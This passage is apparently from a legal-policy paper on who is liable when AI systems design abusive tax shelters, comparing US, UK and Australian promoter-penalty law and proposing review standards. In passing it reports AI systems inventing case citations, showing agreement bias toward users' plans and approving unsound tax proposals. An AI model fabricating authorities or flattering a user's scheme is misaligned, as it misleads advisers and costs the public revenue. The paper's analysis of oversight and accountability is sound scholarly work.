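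A promoter can break this law without knowing that the scheme was bad. However, the court must not impose a penalty if the conduct resulted from a reasonable mistake of fact. It also must not impose one if the conduct resulted from someone else's act, an accident or another cause beyond the promoter's control, provided the promoter took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Since 2024, partners have not been able to use this defence by blaming one another.

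These defences don't cover an AI system's errors well. A partner who believes a model's claim that a loss is deductible has usually made a mistake of law, not of fact. Believing in a figure or transaction that the model invented would be a mistake of fact, but the partner would still have to show that the belief was reasonable. A firm could try to blame the software company instead, but the dispute would then turn to the firm's own checks. An article in LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, warns that practitioners outside tax may also become liable without having realised the risk.

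### Promoters who did not assess the claims

A person can count as a promoter of a scheme while understanding little about it, as *Commissioner of Taxation v Perez (No 2)* (2026) shows. Jose Perez, a tax agent, helped small businesses claim tax incentives for research and development. The Federal Court of Australia found that he had promoted 12 tax exploitation schemes for eight companies, several of them in the coffee trade.

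Perez took clients' ordinary expenses and assigned a flat percentage of each to research, without records to support the figures. For one company, Scaffold Logistics, he also added a consultant's fee of A$140,000 that it had never paid. The company claimed A$898,418, and the tax office reduced this to zero. The judge said Perez showed "an almost complete lack of curiosity" about what his clients had spent on research.

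Two associates found clients for Perez and passed documents back and forth. They corrected spelling and grammar but did not assess the claims, which were outside their expertise. Clients referred by one of them usually paid A$2,000 at the start and a success fee of 18.5 percent of the money obtained. Perez kept 40 percent of the success fee, and the associates got 30 percent each. The judge found that both associates were promoters of the schemes they had worked on. The associates were not defendants, so the judge made the declarations against Perez, whose conduct had made them promoters.

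Perez argued at various points that he had only given advice. The judge distinguished an independent, disinterested adviser from someone whose "advice" is meant to attract clients to a scheme or keep them in it. Helping a client defend a claim during an audit can therefore also count as promotion. This distinction resembles the test of whether a professional would have earned the same fee for rejecting the scheme.

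The judge mostly applied the law as it stood before July 2024 and left the penalty for a later hearing. In December 2024, the same court had made similar findings against an accountant over research claims. Neither case involved AI, but the reasoning easily applies to it. If a language model had produced Perez's percentages, the people who sold the claims would have been just as involved in selling them.

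### The three laws applied to the firm

| | US, section 6700 | UK, Schedule 16 | Australia, Division 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Organising or selling a plan, with a false statement about its tax benefits | Designing, managing, marketing, joining or financing an abusive scheme | Having a substantial role in marketing a scheme and benefiting from it |
| Fault | Knew or had reason to know | None for a marketer | None for a breach, but some reasonable mistakes prevent a penalty |
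| Who acts | IRS, subject to challenge in court | HMRC, after defeating the scheme | Federal Court, at the ATO's request |
| Must a client have lost? | No | Yes | No |
| Penalty in the example | $5 million | $10 million if HMRC defeats all 40 clients | Up to $30 million, or more for a firm with a large turnover |

The differences between US, UK and Australian law matter most if nobody at the firm knew that the strategy would fail. In the US, the penalty then depends on whether the partner should have known. In the UK, the firm loses its fees anyway, unless HMRC chooses to reduce the penalty. In Australia, the firm would also have broken the law, but it could avoid a penalty with a defence based on the facts and proper precautions.

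### When a model did the designing

Of the three countries, only the UK lists designers separately in its law. A firm is a designer if it was "to any extent responsible" for the design, which covers more than thinking of the idea. The firm in the example set the goal, chose one proposal and turned it into documents that clients could sign. That should make it a designer, even if every clever step came from a model. A firm that ran the same request 60 times and kept the most aggressive plan would have an even weaker case that it designed nothing.

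Whether the business that produced a plan counts as a promoter matters mainly when another business finds the clients, since a firm that also sells the scheme is a marketer anyway. In the United States, the business that produced the plan would count only if it had helped organise the arrangement and had made or caused a false statement. In Australia, it would count only if it had encouraged interest in the scheme.

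The Australian Treasury's *Review of tax promoter penalty laws* (2024) notes that schemes increasingly involve several intermediaries. It asks whether promotion should specifically include design, and how to treat associates when one designs a scheme and another markets it. Existing law partly covers designers who leave the marketing to others, because it also prohibits conduct that results in another entity becoming a promoter. A business that generates schemes with AI and supplies them to accountants for resale could break that rule even if it never approached a taxpayer.

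AI also makes it easy to give each client a slightly different scheme. The Australian Treasury says it is unclear when the law allows separate tailored schemes to count as one course of conduct, so the ATO may have to bring a case for each. In the UK, tailoring might work against the firm. HMRC must defeat more than half of the clients before a penalty can apply, but this rule covers only arrangements that are substantially the same, so a truly different version could lead to a penalty after one defeat.

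### The partner who only signed

Suppose the partner only signed the 40 letters, and did not devise the strategy or meet any clients. Under section 6700 the letters are statements about tax benefits, and if the firm used them to persuade clients, the partner took part indirectly in the sales. The penalty would be half of the partner's own income from the scheme. An outside lawyer whom a client hires independently to review the plan is in a better position, because that lawyer does not organise or sell anything.

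Under UK law, a person whose advice goes into a design becomes a designer only if the advice suggested an arrangement, or a change to one, with the aim of a tax advantage. The person must also have known, or been reasonably expected to know, that someone would probably use the advice for an abusive scheme. Oddly, a partner who fixes a flaw in the AI system's plan is more likely to count as a designer than one who does less work and simply approves it, because the fix suggests a change.

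The partner who only approves a plan could still be a marketer, because Schedule 16 covers anyone who passes on information about a plan with a view to the client entering into it. An opinion letter used to close a sale might well qualify. The accountant in Rood's example, who gave clients an overview of a strategy and introduced them to a law firm, could also be a marketer. The penalty would be whatever the accountant earned from the introduction, which might be nothing.

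In Australia, a partner who shares the profits and whose letters are central to the sales pitch would struggle to claim the exception for advice. Perez's associates had less to do with the substance of their schemes than this partner. Employees have more protection. Distributing someone else's material does not make an employee a promoter, and the ATO cannot seek a penalty from an employee if the court has already penalised the employer over the same scheme. UK employees usually fall outside the rules as well, because the rules cover only designers, managers and marketers who are carrying on a business. In the US, section 6700 has no equivalent exemption for employees.

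### The company that supplies the model

An AI company could in theory be a promoter or an enabler under all three laws. Under most of the provisions, it makes a large difference whether its product is a general assistant or a tool for finding tax schemes.

Section 6700 would require the company to have reason to know that a particular statement about tax was false. The maker of a general chatbot will rarely have reason to know this about one answer among millions. A company that sells a scheme-finding tool, reviews its proposals and advertises the savings is much more exposed to liability. Charging a percentage of the tax saved would also make it look more like a participant in the sale than a supplier of the tool.

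Section 6701 exempts people who provide "typing, reproducing, or other mechanical assistance". An AI company might invoke this for a tool that fills in forms, but it would be hard to describe inventing a seven-step transaction as mechanical assistance. The penalty applies only if the company knows that the document would understate someone's tax, so the exemption is unlikely to matter for most AI companies.

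Under the UK's rules on design, a company could argue that its model only gave advice. It would then be liable only if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that someone would probably use the advice for an abusive scheme. A model's warnings could also matter, because advice does not "suggest" a plan if it can reasonably be read as recommending against it. A company is therefore safer if its chatbot describes a tax shelter and advises the user to avoid it than if the chatbot adds a standard disclaimer to an enthusiastic proposal.

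The marketing rule, by contrast, requires no knowledge, and a business can be a marketer simply by making a plan available for a client to use. If a chatbot gives a taxpayer a complete scheme and the taxpayer carries it out, the company that runs the chatbot arguably counts as a marketer. The company would reply that the user got the plan from a general tool, and that Parliament had in mind people who sell schemes. That seems the more natural reading for a general assistant, but less so for a subscription service that sends its customers ready-made schemes.

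In Australia, advertising a chatbot is not the same as encouraging interest in a scheme. The Australian Treasury counts "digital service providers" among tax intermediaries, but intermediaries are a much wider group than promoters. An AI company is at greater risk from the rule against making *another* entity a promoter, because an accounting firm might start selling a scheme the company's model proposed. The company faces no penalty if it did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that its conduct would have this result. This exception again protects the provider of a general assistant much better than the provider of a specialist tool. Division 290 also covers conduct outside Australia, so being based abroad does not exempt a company.

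The tool's purpose therefore seems a sensible dividing line, but the product's label shouldn't decide what that purpose is. A company could call its software a general financial assistant while selling it mainly to shelter promoters. What the company trained the system to do, whom it sold to and how it charged would be better evidence.

### Clients who go straight to a chatbot

Now suppose there is no accounting firm. Forty taxpayers each ask a general chatbot how to reduce the tax on a large gain, receive much the same plan and use it. The public loses the same $120 million, but nobody has organised the scheme or sold it to them. The UK schedule also expressly excludes taxpayers from being enablers of their own arrangements.

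That leaves only the 40 clients to pursue. Promoter laws were meant to make enforcement easier than pursuing each taxpayer. According to the Australian Treasury, the tax office usually learns about a promoter by reviewing a client's affairs. One audit can then lead the office to the firm's other clients. An audit of one chatbot user reveals nothing about the other 39, unless the AI company keeps records and the law gives the tax office access to them.

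Even if the AI company counted as an enabler, penalties based on fees would be tiny. If each client paid $20 for a month's subscription, the company would have received $800 in total, only part of it for the tax plan. The UK penalty could not exceed $800, and the US penalty would be at most $400. Australia's maximum penalty for a company, A$18.2 million, does not depend on the fee, but the ATO would first have to prove that the company had encouraged interest in the scheme.

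The same difference applies to people who spread AI-generated schemes on social media. Someone who posts a plan for free has no gross income from which to calculate the US penalty and no fee from which to calculate the UK one. Australia replaced "consideration" with "benefit" in 2024, and its Treasury notes that social media can raise a promoter's profile in ways that "aren't strictly financial". An influencer there who gains followers from a scheme could face a penalty of up to 5,000 units, or A$1.82 million. Legislators who expect schemes to become cheap or free should avoid a penalty that is only a share of the fee.

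Rules on who may give tax advice could fill some of the gap. In July 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) announced a bill with criminal penalties for unregistered tax preparers and bans of up to 10 years for registered ones. The bill was still before Parliament when The Tax Institute, a professional body, commented on the related draft regulations. Such rules might cover a company that charges for personal tax advice from a chatbot, but they would not help when a user treats a general assistant as an accountant.

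### Schemes outside tax

Suppose a drug company asks an AI system how to delay competition from cheaper copies of its medicine. The system proposes patenting a slow-release version and withdrawing the old one just before its patent expires, so that pharmacists cannot easily substitute the copies. A patent lawyer reviews and approves the plan, then sells it to three other manufacturers, and patients and insurers pay more for years.

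No equivalent of section 6700 covers the lawyer who sold this plan. Competition law might cover the manufacturers. In *New York v. Actavis* (2015), a US appeals court stopped a company from withdrawing an older Alzheimer's drug in similar circumstances. The order was against the manufacturer, not its advisers.

Without a promoter statute, a regulator would have to fall back on general law, and each of the obvious options has a gap:

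- **Aiding someone else's offence.** This normally requires an offence by the client, plus some knowledge on the adviser's part. A plan that complies with the wording of a rule may involve no offence at all. In US securities law, the regulator can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to a violation. Investors cannot sue such helpers under the main anti-fraud provision, as the Supreme Court decided in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994).
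- **Fraud.** This usually requires a dishonest statement or concealment. If the drug company files accurate patent applications and openly announces the withdrawal, there may be none.
- **Consumer protection.** These laws mostly help customers whom a seller has misled. The manufacturers got exactly what they paid for, and the patients bought nothing from the lawyer.

Even in tax, general law is a weak substitute for rules aimed at promoters. The Australian Treasury lists aiding, fraud and consumer protection laws that might apply to people who promote tax schemes, but says that tax intermediaries are rarely prosecuted under the criminal provisions, which typically apply only to taxpayers.

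A legislator could extend the promoter model to other fields, but deciding which plans it should cover would be harder than copying the definition of "promoter". Tax law already has rules for deciding when a transaction that fits the wording is still not allowed, such as the economic substance doctrine and the UK's abuse test. Patent and securities law have no equally general rule. Patent law rewards improvements to existing drugs, and securities rules include exemptions that companies are meant to use. If a law banned selling plans that "defeat the purpose" of such rules, honest advisers would have to guess which purpose a court would apply.

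A narrower statute could let a regulator name specific practices, as the IRS does with listed transactions, and penalise anyone who sells them afterwards. This would give advisers fair warning, but it would not cover the first sales of a new scheme, and an AI system could propose a variation as soon as the regulator published the list. Professional bodies can act sooner, because they can discipline a member for breaching professional standards even when no promoter statute applies. But they can discipline only their own members, so they could sanction the patent lawyer but not an unlicensed consultant who sold the same plan.

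## Deciding what the professional should have known and checked

In the hypothetical example, the firm would owe a US promoter penalty of $5 million if the partner had reason to know that the opinion letters were false. Otherwise, it would probably owe nothing under section 6700. That depends on what a competent partner would have checked before signing. US practice rules already require advisers to verify an AI system's work, but the court rulings so far mostly concern invented case citations. A tax shelter can fail even if every authority cited for it is real, so it needs a different kind of review.

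### The rules for US tax practitioners

The Treasury's Circular 230 governs the lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS or give written advice on federal tax. The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility enforces it and can censure advisers or suspend or bar them from practice. The eCFR's *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* contains the five duties that matter most here.

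| Duty | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter needs, which an adviser may gain by study or by consulting an expert | The partner must understand every area of law that the AI system's plan draws on |
| Diligence | Care that statements to clients and to the Treasury are correct | Each of the 40 letters is such a statement |
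| Reliance on others | Good faith, and no reason to think the other person is wrong, unqualified or improperly conflicted | The partner may use a colleague's valuation, within limits |
| Written advice | Reasonable assumptions, reasonable efforts to find the facts, and an analysis that ignores the chance of escaping audit | The partner cannot simply adopt the facts in the plan |
| Firm procedures | Reasonable steps by whoever runs the tax practice to set up adequate procedures and see that staff follow them | The head of tax may be at fault without having read the plan |

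An ordinary mistake does not lead to discipline. When the Treasury issued the current rules, it explained in the Federal Register (2014) that the IRS can sanction an adviser for incompetence if the conduct was reckless or grossly incompetent, and that a pattern of incompetent conduct may establish a violation. The ban on recommending unreasonable return positions has a similar threshold. The partner could therefore have had reason to know that the letters were false, lose half the income from the scheme under section 6700, and still keep the right to practise. The IRS might argue that 40 wrong letters are a pattern, and the partner would reply that a single mistake was copied into all of them.

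The rule on written advice also has a gap. When an adviser knows that someone else will use an opinion to sell a tax-avoidance plan, the IRS must give extra weight to the risk that the adviser does not know the buyers' circumstances. This requirement does not apply when the seller is one of the adviser's own colleagues, so a firm that sells its own plan with its own letters, as in the example, faces only the general test of what a reasonable practitioner would have done.

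### The stricter rules of 2004

Between the shelter scandals and 2014, Circular 230 was much more specific about opinion letters. The Treasury's rules on "covered opinions" applied to listed transactions and to any plan whose principal purpose was avoiding tax. They also applied if avoidance was only a significant purpose and the letter concluded that the plan would probably succeed, or if a promoter would use the letter in marketing. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the writer of a covered opinion had to:

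- list every factual assumption, and every client statement the opinion relied on, in separate sections;
- consider all the significant tax issues, generally without assuming that any of them would come out in the client's favour;
- apply relevant doctrines developed by judges, such as economic substance;
- avoid assuming that the deal had a business purpose or could make a profit before tax.

The last requirement addresses the kind of client statement that KPMG relied on in its BLIPS opinion. KPMG itself had drafted that statement, which said the client expected a reasonable profit. Under the 2004 rules, a client's statement about business purpose had to describe that purpose specifically, and the opinion's writer could not use it if he knew or should have known that it was wrong.

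The Treasury withdrew these rules in June 2014. The Journal of Accountancy reported that practitioners widely considered them unworkable. Advisers spent hours deciding whether a piece of advice was a covered opinion, and many added a disclaimer to every email, even those unrelated to tax. The Treasury estimated that dropping the required disclosures would save at least $5,333,200, based on 100,000 practitioners spending eight minutes each, which works out at $400 an hour. It expected much larger savings because advisers would no longer have to work out whether the rules applied, but it did not estimate them.

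The current rule covers all written tax advice, but it does not require advisers to set out the facts, the law or their reasoning. Circular 230 now mentions judicial doctrines only in a list of recommended best practices. Advisers still have to consider economic substance, because Congress wrote that doctrine into the tax code in 2010. But the IRS can no longer prove fault just by showing that a covered opinion left the doctrine out, which was itself a breach under the 2004 rules. It now has to show that the adviser acted unreasonably in all the circumstances.

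Restoring the old rules for every email would also bring back the disclaimers. A narrower version could apply only to opinions on plans that a firm sells to several clients. Advisers would know when they were writing such an opinion, and the cost would be small compared with a $250,000 fee.

### What the IRS has told advisers about AI

On June 24, 2026, the Office of Professional Responsibility published Alert 2026-19, which explains how Circular 230 applies to generative AI but creates no new duties. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* goes through the alert's advice rule by rule. Advisers should treat AI-written text as a starting point and check its facts, citations and calculations. They should understand how the system produces its answers and where it tends to go wrong. Firms should train their staff, monitor accuracy and vet outside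 tools. If nobody can see how a system reached its conclusion, relying on it for written advice "may be unreasonable".

The office also warned advisers to protect client data and not to bill for hours that the software saved. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes the office as saying that final decisions must rest with qualified professionals.

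The demand for technical knowledge rests on the general duty of competence. In December 2024 the IRS proposed adding technological competence to Circular 230 explicitly, but the text in force in August 2026 did not include it.

The alert focuses on false output. Its examples are court filings with fake citations and a Deloitte Australia report with invented quotations, for which the firm refunded part of its fee to the Australian government. It gives advisers little help with a plan that cites real law accurately but is still abusive. A partner who checked the facts, citations and calculations in the Ervins' option trade might have found nothing wrong, because the court decision existed, the brothers' companies had bought and sold the options, and the arithmetic was correct.

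Stromsem (2026), in *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice*, says the guidance is broad and general, partly because the technology is still changing. That is reasonable for an introductory document, but the lack of detail matters because firms will base their checklists on the guidance. The model policy in the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* includes legal conclusions among the things a person should verify, but most of its practical safeguards, such as verification logs and a second reader for citations, are meant to catch authorities that do not exist.

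### Why courts have started with invented citations

Two US Tax Court cases show how little a court needs to find fault with an invented citation. In *Thomas v. Commissioner* (2024), a taxpayer was disputing less than $10,000 in tax on unreimbursed work expenses. Judge Ronald Buch could not find three of the four cases cited in the pretrial memorandum from the taxpayer's lawyer. The lawyer said she had not reviewed the memorandum, which a new paralegal had written. She said she had not used AI herself, but she did not seem to know whether the paralegal had.

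The judge did not need to find out, because under the court's rules a lawyer who signs a pleading certifies that she has read it and made a reasonable inquiry into the law. He struck the memorandum from the record as a symbolic sanction but imposed no fine, because the lawyer was serving a client of modest means who might otherwise have had no lawyer.

In the second case, the U.S. Tax Court's *Clinco v. Commissioner* (2026), a restaurant owner's lawyer argued that an IRS notice was invalid without a handwritten signature. Three of the four cases he cited appeared to be AI inventions. The IRS listed the problems in its reply, but the lawyer did not explain them and cited one of the cases again. Judge Mark Holmes called the fabrications unacceptable but thought embarrassment was enough of a penalty "for now". He too noted that the record did not clearly establish whether the lawyer had used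 AI.

Other courts have been harsher. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal court in New York entered a default judgment against a defendant in February 2026 after his lawyer repeatedly filed false citations. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) reports that the Minnesota Tax Court referred a lawyer to the disciplinary authorities over an AI-written brief.

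These rulings are useful for assigning responsibility because they base fault on signing without checking, so the judges did not have to reconstruct what the software had done. But the proof was unusually simple. One citation in *Clinco* led to a page from a different case on a different subject, which anyone with the right volume could confirm in minutes. By contrast, it took a Senate investigation to show what the reviewers of BLIPS had thought.

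The memorandum in *Thomas* was also broadly right about the law, although the cases it cited were wrong. An opinion letter supporting an abusive tax shelter, by contrast, cites real cases but reaches a wrong conclusion. A judge reads every court filing, but an opinion letter usually stays in the client's files unless the IRS opens an audit.

Writing for Bloomberg Government, the tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva uses the phrase "technically perfect sham" for an AI plan that satisfies the text of the tax code but has no economic substance. His argument that language models cannot apply doctrines about purpose at all is too strong, and he cites no test of current models. A model can analyse economic substance if asked, but the answer depends on facts about the client and the deal, which the model has to get from the people using it.

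### A review that could catch a shelter

The trust-fund straddle that o1-preview proposed is a good test of what a review should include. In that plan, other investors' money cuts the taxpayer's share of a fund from 80 to 20 percent between a $1 million loss and a matching gain. An adequate review would have five parts:

1. **Check the authorities on both sides.** The reviewer confirms that every statute and case exists, remains in force and supports the point. Then the reviewer looks for law against the plan. The model could not have done this second search, because it had only selected excerpts.
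2. **Test the assumed facts.** If the fund is worth $10 million, the taxpayer's share is $8 million. For that to become 20 percent, the fund must grow to $40 million, so other people have to invest $30 million between two trades in the same year. The reviewer needs to know who they are and why they would do it.
3. **Test the economic substance.** The deal must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. If the new investors pay a fair price, the taxpayer keeps the value of 80 percent of the gain but reports only 20 percent of it. The $600,000 net loss exists only on the tax return.
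4. **Read the rule for its purpose.** The reviewer should read the legislative history of the straddle rules and any IRS notices on similar deals, then ask whether Congress would have wanted to allow this deduction.
5. **Have someone argue the other side.** A second reader writes the strongest case the IRS could make. This person should earn the same whether or not the firm sells the plan, and should not have worked on the first opinion.

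On the facts given, the plan would probably fail the third part. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner*, a couple had to pay penalties over an insurance arrangement that lacked economic substance. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that the court first had to decide whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant to the transactions. A careful reviewer has to consider that question too, because some tax benefits are available to people whose only motive is to get them.

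The fifth part is the easiest to do badly. KPMG had two critical reviewers, Mark Watson and Steven Rosenthal, but it sold BLIPS anyway. Brown & Wood's second opinion was not an independent check. A firm can reduce this problem by requiring a written answer to the strongest objection before the first sale. For BLIPS, KPMG would have had to explain how clients could expect a profit from trades that needed to earn 240 percent a year to break even.

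A second AI system could draft the case against the plan at almost no cost. It should not be the only source of criticism, because the models tested in 2025 showed agreement bias. The full review is for plans that a firm sells to many clients. An adviser helping a shopkeeper with an ordinary deduction needs only a short version of the first two parts of the review.

### How well people catch an AI system's errors

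Even a conscientious partner may miss a flaw in a polished proposal. People tend to accept an automated system's answer when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on research from several fields, including experiments published in 2025, and concludes that human oversight fails easily. Reviewers overlook wrong outputs or do not intervene effectively, and they sometimes introduce their own mistakes. Badly designed oversight can also make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

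Their paper offers a framework and reports no experiment, so it gives no error rate that a court could apply to a tax partner. Rates from other fields, such as medical imaging, would not transfer easily, because a radiologist's error may become apparent when the patient returns, while a partner may never learn that an opinion was wrong.

A rough calculation shows that the miss rate matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 100 AI proposals, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 69, of which 38 were unsound. Suppose the partner approves all 31 sound ones.

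| Share of unsound proposals the partner catches | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are unsound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 55% |
| Half | 19 | 38% |
| Four in five | About 8 | About 20% |

A partner who caught four out of five bad plans would be doing well by most standards, but about one in five of the plans the firm sold would still be unsound.

Gaube and colleagues write that detecting errors depends on how visible the errors are, how capable the reviewer is, what the reviewer can do about them, and how much time and what resources are available. A court can examine most of these factors by asking how many proposals the partner reviewed that week, whether the partner knew the relevant area of law, and whether anyone at the firm had ever stopped a sale.

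A firm could also measure how often its partners miss errors. It could add plans with one broken step, like the altered strategies in Shelter Check, to the partners' review queue and count how many they approve. If they approved half, the firm would have reason to know that a partner's approval was weak evidence that a plan was sound.

Evidence of automation bias may excuse a partner who reviewed a single unusual plan, since a competent colleague could have made the same mistake. It is a poor excuse for the firm, which decides how many plans each partner reviews and how long they have.

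### Three standards of knowledge

A legislature can choose among at least three fault standards for people who ratify AI-generated schemes. Two already exist in US tax law. The third would presume that anyone who sells a scheme knew about its flaws, unless the seller proves they reviewed it properly.

| Standard | Partner who saw the flaw | Partner who never looked | Partner who reviewed carefully but misjudged the law |
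|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Liable, if the government can prove it | Not liable | Not liable |
| Reason to know | Liable | Liable if a competent review would have found the flaw | Usually not liable |
| Presumed knowledge | Liable | Liable | Not liable if the partner can prove the review |

Requiring proof of actual knowledge works badly when the idea comes from an AI system. The requirement gives partners a reason not to look into the idea, and a partner working alone with the system may leave no emails like Watson's. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the government must then prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

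"Reason to know" is fairer because it depends on the facts the partner had. A large tax loss with almost no real loss is a warning sign, whoever proposed the plan. Researchers published evidence of agreement bias in 2025, so a partner can hardly argue that a second AI system's approval was a sufficient check.

This standard is weak because it depends on what competent professionals normally do. Hatfield (2019), in *Professionally Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, points out that early users of a new tool have no established customs to follow. And if most firms approve AI plans after a quick read, a defendant can say that a quick read is normal. Courts do not have to accept that defense. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though most of the industry did without them.

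A presumption would help most with proof, because it would put the burden of proving the review on the seller, which has the evidence. The firm knows what its partner read and how it used the AI system, while the tax authority has to piece this together years later. Firms might still produce impressive files without changing any decisions, as KPMG did with BLIPS. To rebut the presumption, a firm should therefore have to show that it completed the review before the first sale and answered the main objection on the merits.

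The presumption should also be narrow because, like strict liability, it would otherwise burden advice that the law permits even when the advised position is unlikely to succeed. The presumption makes most sense for a firm that sells substantially the same plan to several clients, if the legislature is unwilling to make that firm strictly liable. "Reason to know" is a better standard for one-off advice and for employees such as Watson, who reviewed BLIPS but did not run the business that sold it.

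### When the client relied on the adviser

The AI system's role could weaken the client's defence against penalties, because the opinion must be based on the adviser's own analysis. If the partner merely approved the system's reasoning, the IRS could argue that the partner had done no such analysis. The 20 percent penalties would total $24 million for the 40 clients in the example, many of whom would then try to recover the money from the firm.

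US courts have also generally refused to accept a client's reliance on a scheme's promoter, because the promoter has an obvious interest in the sale. The defence does not cover transactions without economic substance either, so the clients of a firm that sells tax shelters may have much less protection than they paid for.

None of this reduces the firm's responsibility. The client's defence concerns what the client could reasonably believe. The more reasonable it was to trust the partner, the more the partner's signature contributed to the harm.

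### When the adviser relied on the AI system

The partner might also claim to have relied on the AI system as they would on any other expert. Circular 230 presumes that advisers were diligent if they relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in "engaging, supervising, training, and evaluating the person". In 2014 the Treasury extended a separate rule, on relying on advice, to advice from any other person, including appraisers and others outside the tax profession. A language model is not a person, so neither provision clearly covers reliance on one.

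The partner could argue that the software company is a person and the plan is its work product. Even if a court accepted this, the partner would still need a good reason to trust the source. The company probably never saw the client's facts, and it may well tell customers in its terms of use to check the output. Professional standards for US accountants lead to much the same result. Members may reasonably rely on tools, but they remain responsible for the work and may not let a tool replace their professional judgment.

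Hatfield thinks the rules for relying on a human expert are the right model for AI, so advisers should be able to rely on a system they reasonably believe to be reliable, provided they have no reason to doubt the particular plan. He sees a practical difficulty when judging the plan takes expertise the adviser lacks. An adviser can question a human expert and learn from the answers. Tax software could not hold such a conversation in 2019, when Hatfield was writing. Current systems can, but one with agreement bias may answer each question in a way that makes the plan sound better, so an adviser who asks only friendly questions learns little.

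Taxpayers who use a chatbot without an adviser raise a related problem. In *Tax Advice and AI*, Soled and Galler consider how Congress, the Treasury, the IRS and the courts should respond as more people rely on AI advice for their tax returns. They observe that neither paying a professional nor doing one's own research has ever guaranteed protection from penalties. Accepting reliance on a chatbot as a defence would put tax revenue at risk, because a free answer would then provide some of the penalty protection that clients now buy from a professional, without the plan being reviewed by anyone who could lose a licence over it.

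### Certified tax software

Hatfield's solution is to have experts test the software in advance. Private panels of accountants and tax lawyers would try out tax-planning systems on simulated problems, for a fee paid by the developers. He compares them to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for fire safety, and to the Orthodox Union, which certifies kosher food. A system would need the votes of a supermajority of the panel, which would assess five things:

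- whether the system's advice is accurate;
- whether it identifies the facts that matter most to its conclusion;
- whether it communicates its uncertainty, including disagreements among courts;
- whether it engages the professional, at a minimum by testing whether he or she understands the plan;
- whether it keeps records that could later show good faith.

In return, the IRS would treat good-faith reliance on a certified system as reasonable. An adviser whose advice was wrong would have to prove good faith, but not the quality of the software. The Treasury would write this defence into the rules on return preparers' penalties and Circular 230.

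The proposal would let a panel test a system on hundreds of cases, which no single adviser can do. It would also give developers a commercial reason to build tools that explain their own weaknesses. The requirement to test the professional's understanding is especially useful, because a partner who cannot explain why a plan works should not sign it.

The defence could also excuse careless approval. A partner might answer the software's questions correctly, see that the system is certified and stop thinking about whether the plan is abusive. Hatfield's accuracy test makes this more likely because it focuses on whether the advice would probably succeed. Panels can judge that well for familiar problems, such as how much of a small company's profit its owner should take as salary. But they cannot test a system on tax shelters that nobody has invented yet, and firms would want the defence most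 for those plans.

Two further problems have become more serious since 2019. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a certificate may describe a system that advisers no longer use. If thousands of advisers relied on the same certified system, one error could affect far more tax returns than BLIPS did. The panels would also depend on fees from the companies they assess, a familiar weakness of gatekeepers. Hatfield's safeguards are strict qualifications for panel members and oversight by the Office of Professional Responsibility, but that office might not discover a bad certificate until after the tax was lost.

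The defence would not automatically protect the firm in the example, because Hatfield does not propose to change section 6700, but the firm could still present the certificate as evidence that it had no reason to know the letters were false. A legislature that adopted the defence should therefore limit it to advice tailored to one client, and exclude listed transactions and any plan that a firm markets to several clients. An adviser who made an honest mistake while using certified software to answer a shopkeeper's question would then have some protection, but a firm that sold the same tax loss 40 times would still have to defend its own review.

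## Dividing responsibility among developer, firm, individual and client

The partner signed the 40 letters, but others were also involved. A software company built the AI system, the firm set the price and the partner's workload, a junior colleague may have checked the plan first, and each client filed a tax return. Responsibility is divided badly if each party blames another until nobody is held responsible, or if they all blame the last human who signed.

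Accountability weakens when many people or systems each contribute part of an act, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. BLIPS got through KPMG's review this way because nearly everyone who approved it was relying on someone else's judgment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes two related ideas. Business ethicists call it a problem of "many hands" when a company causes harm and no individual is clearly responsible. In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm that its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control.

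Many parties contributed to the 40 letters, but this does not obviously leave a responsibility gap. The firm only had to read the AI system's proposal properly before selling it, which did not require foreseeing what the system would propose.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and its makers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Uber test car that struck and killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated driving system had failed to recognise the cyclist, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who only watch a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening, so they make poor backups.

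Experts can be held responsible for an AI system's errors. Kroll and colleagues observe that if a medical chatbot recommends the wrong medicine, people blame the nurse who failed to catch it. According to New Law Journal, the British doctors' defence organisation MPS has warned that clinicians may bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system, because the law does not clearly treat such systems as products.

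The partner in the example is a poor fit for this description. The Uber driver had moments to react, while the partner could take weeks, ask questions and refuse to sign. The partner also shared in $10 million of fees. A junior employee who has to clear 30 AI-written plans a day is much closer to the driver. These cases differ in how much control the person had, which a signature alone does not show.

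### Whom people blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 members of an online panel. Participants held a person more responsible for wrongdoing when the person's teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. In one experiment, they read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An investigation then found that the pair had falsified customers' financial information. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the two, giving the employee about 65 points when the teammate was an AI system and 51 when it was a colleague.

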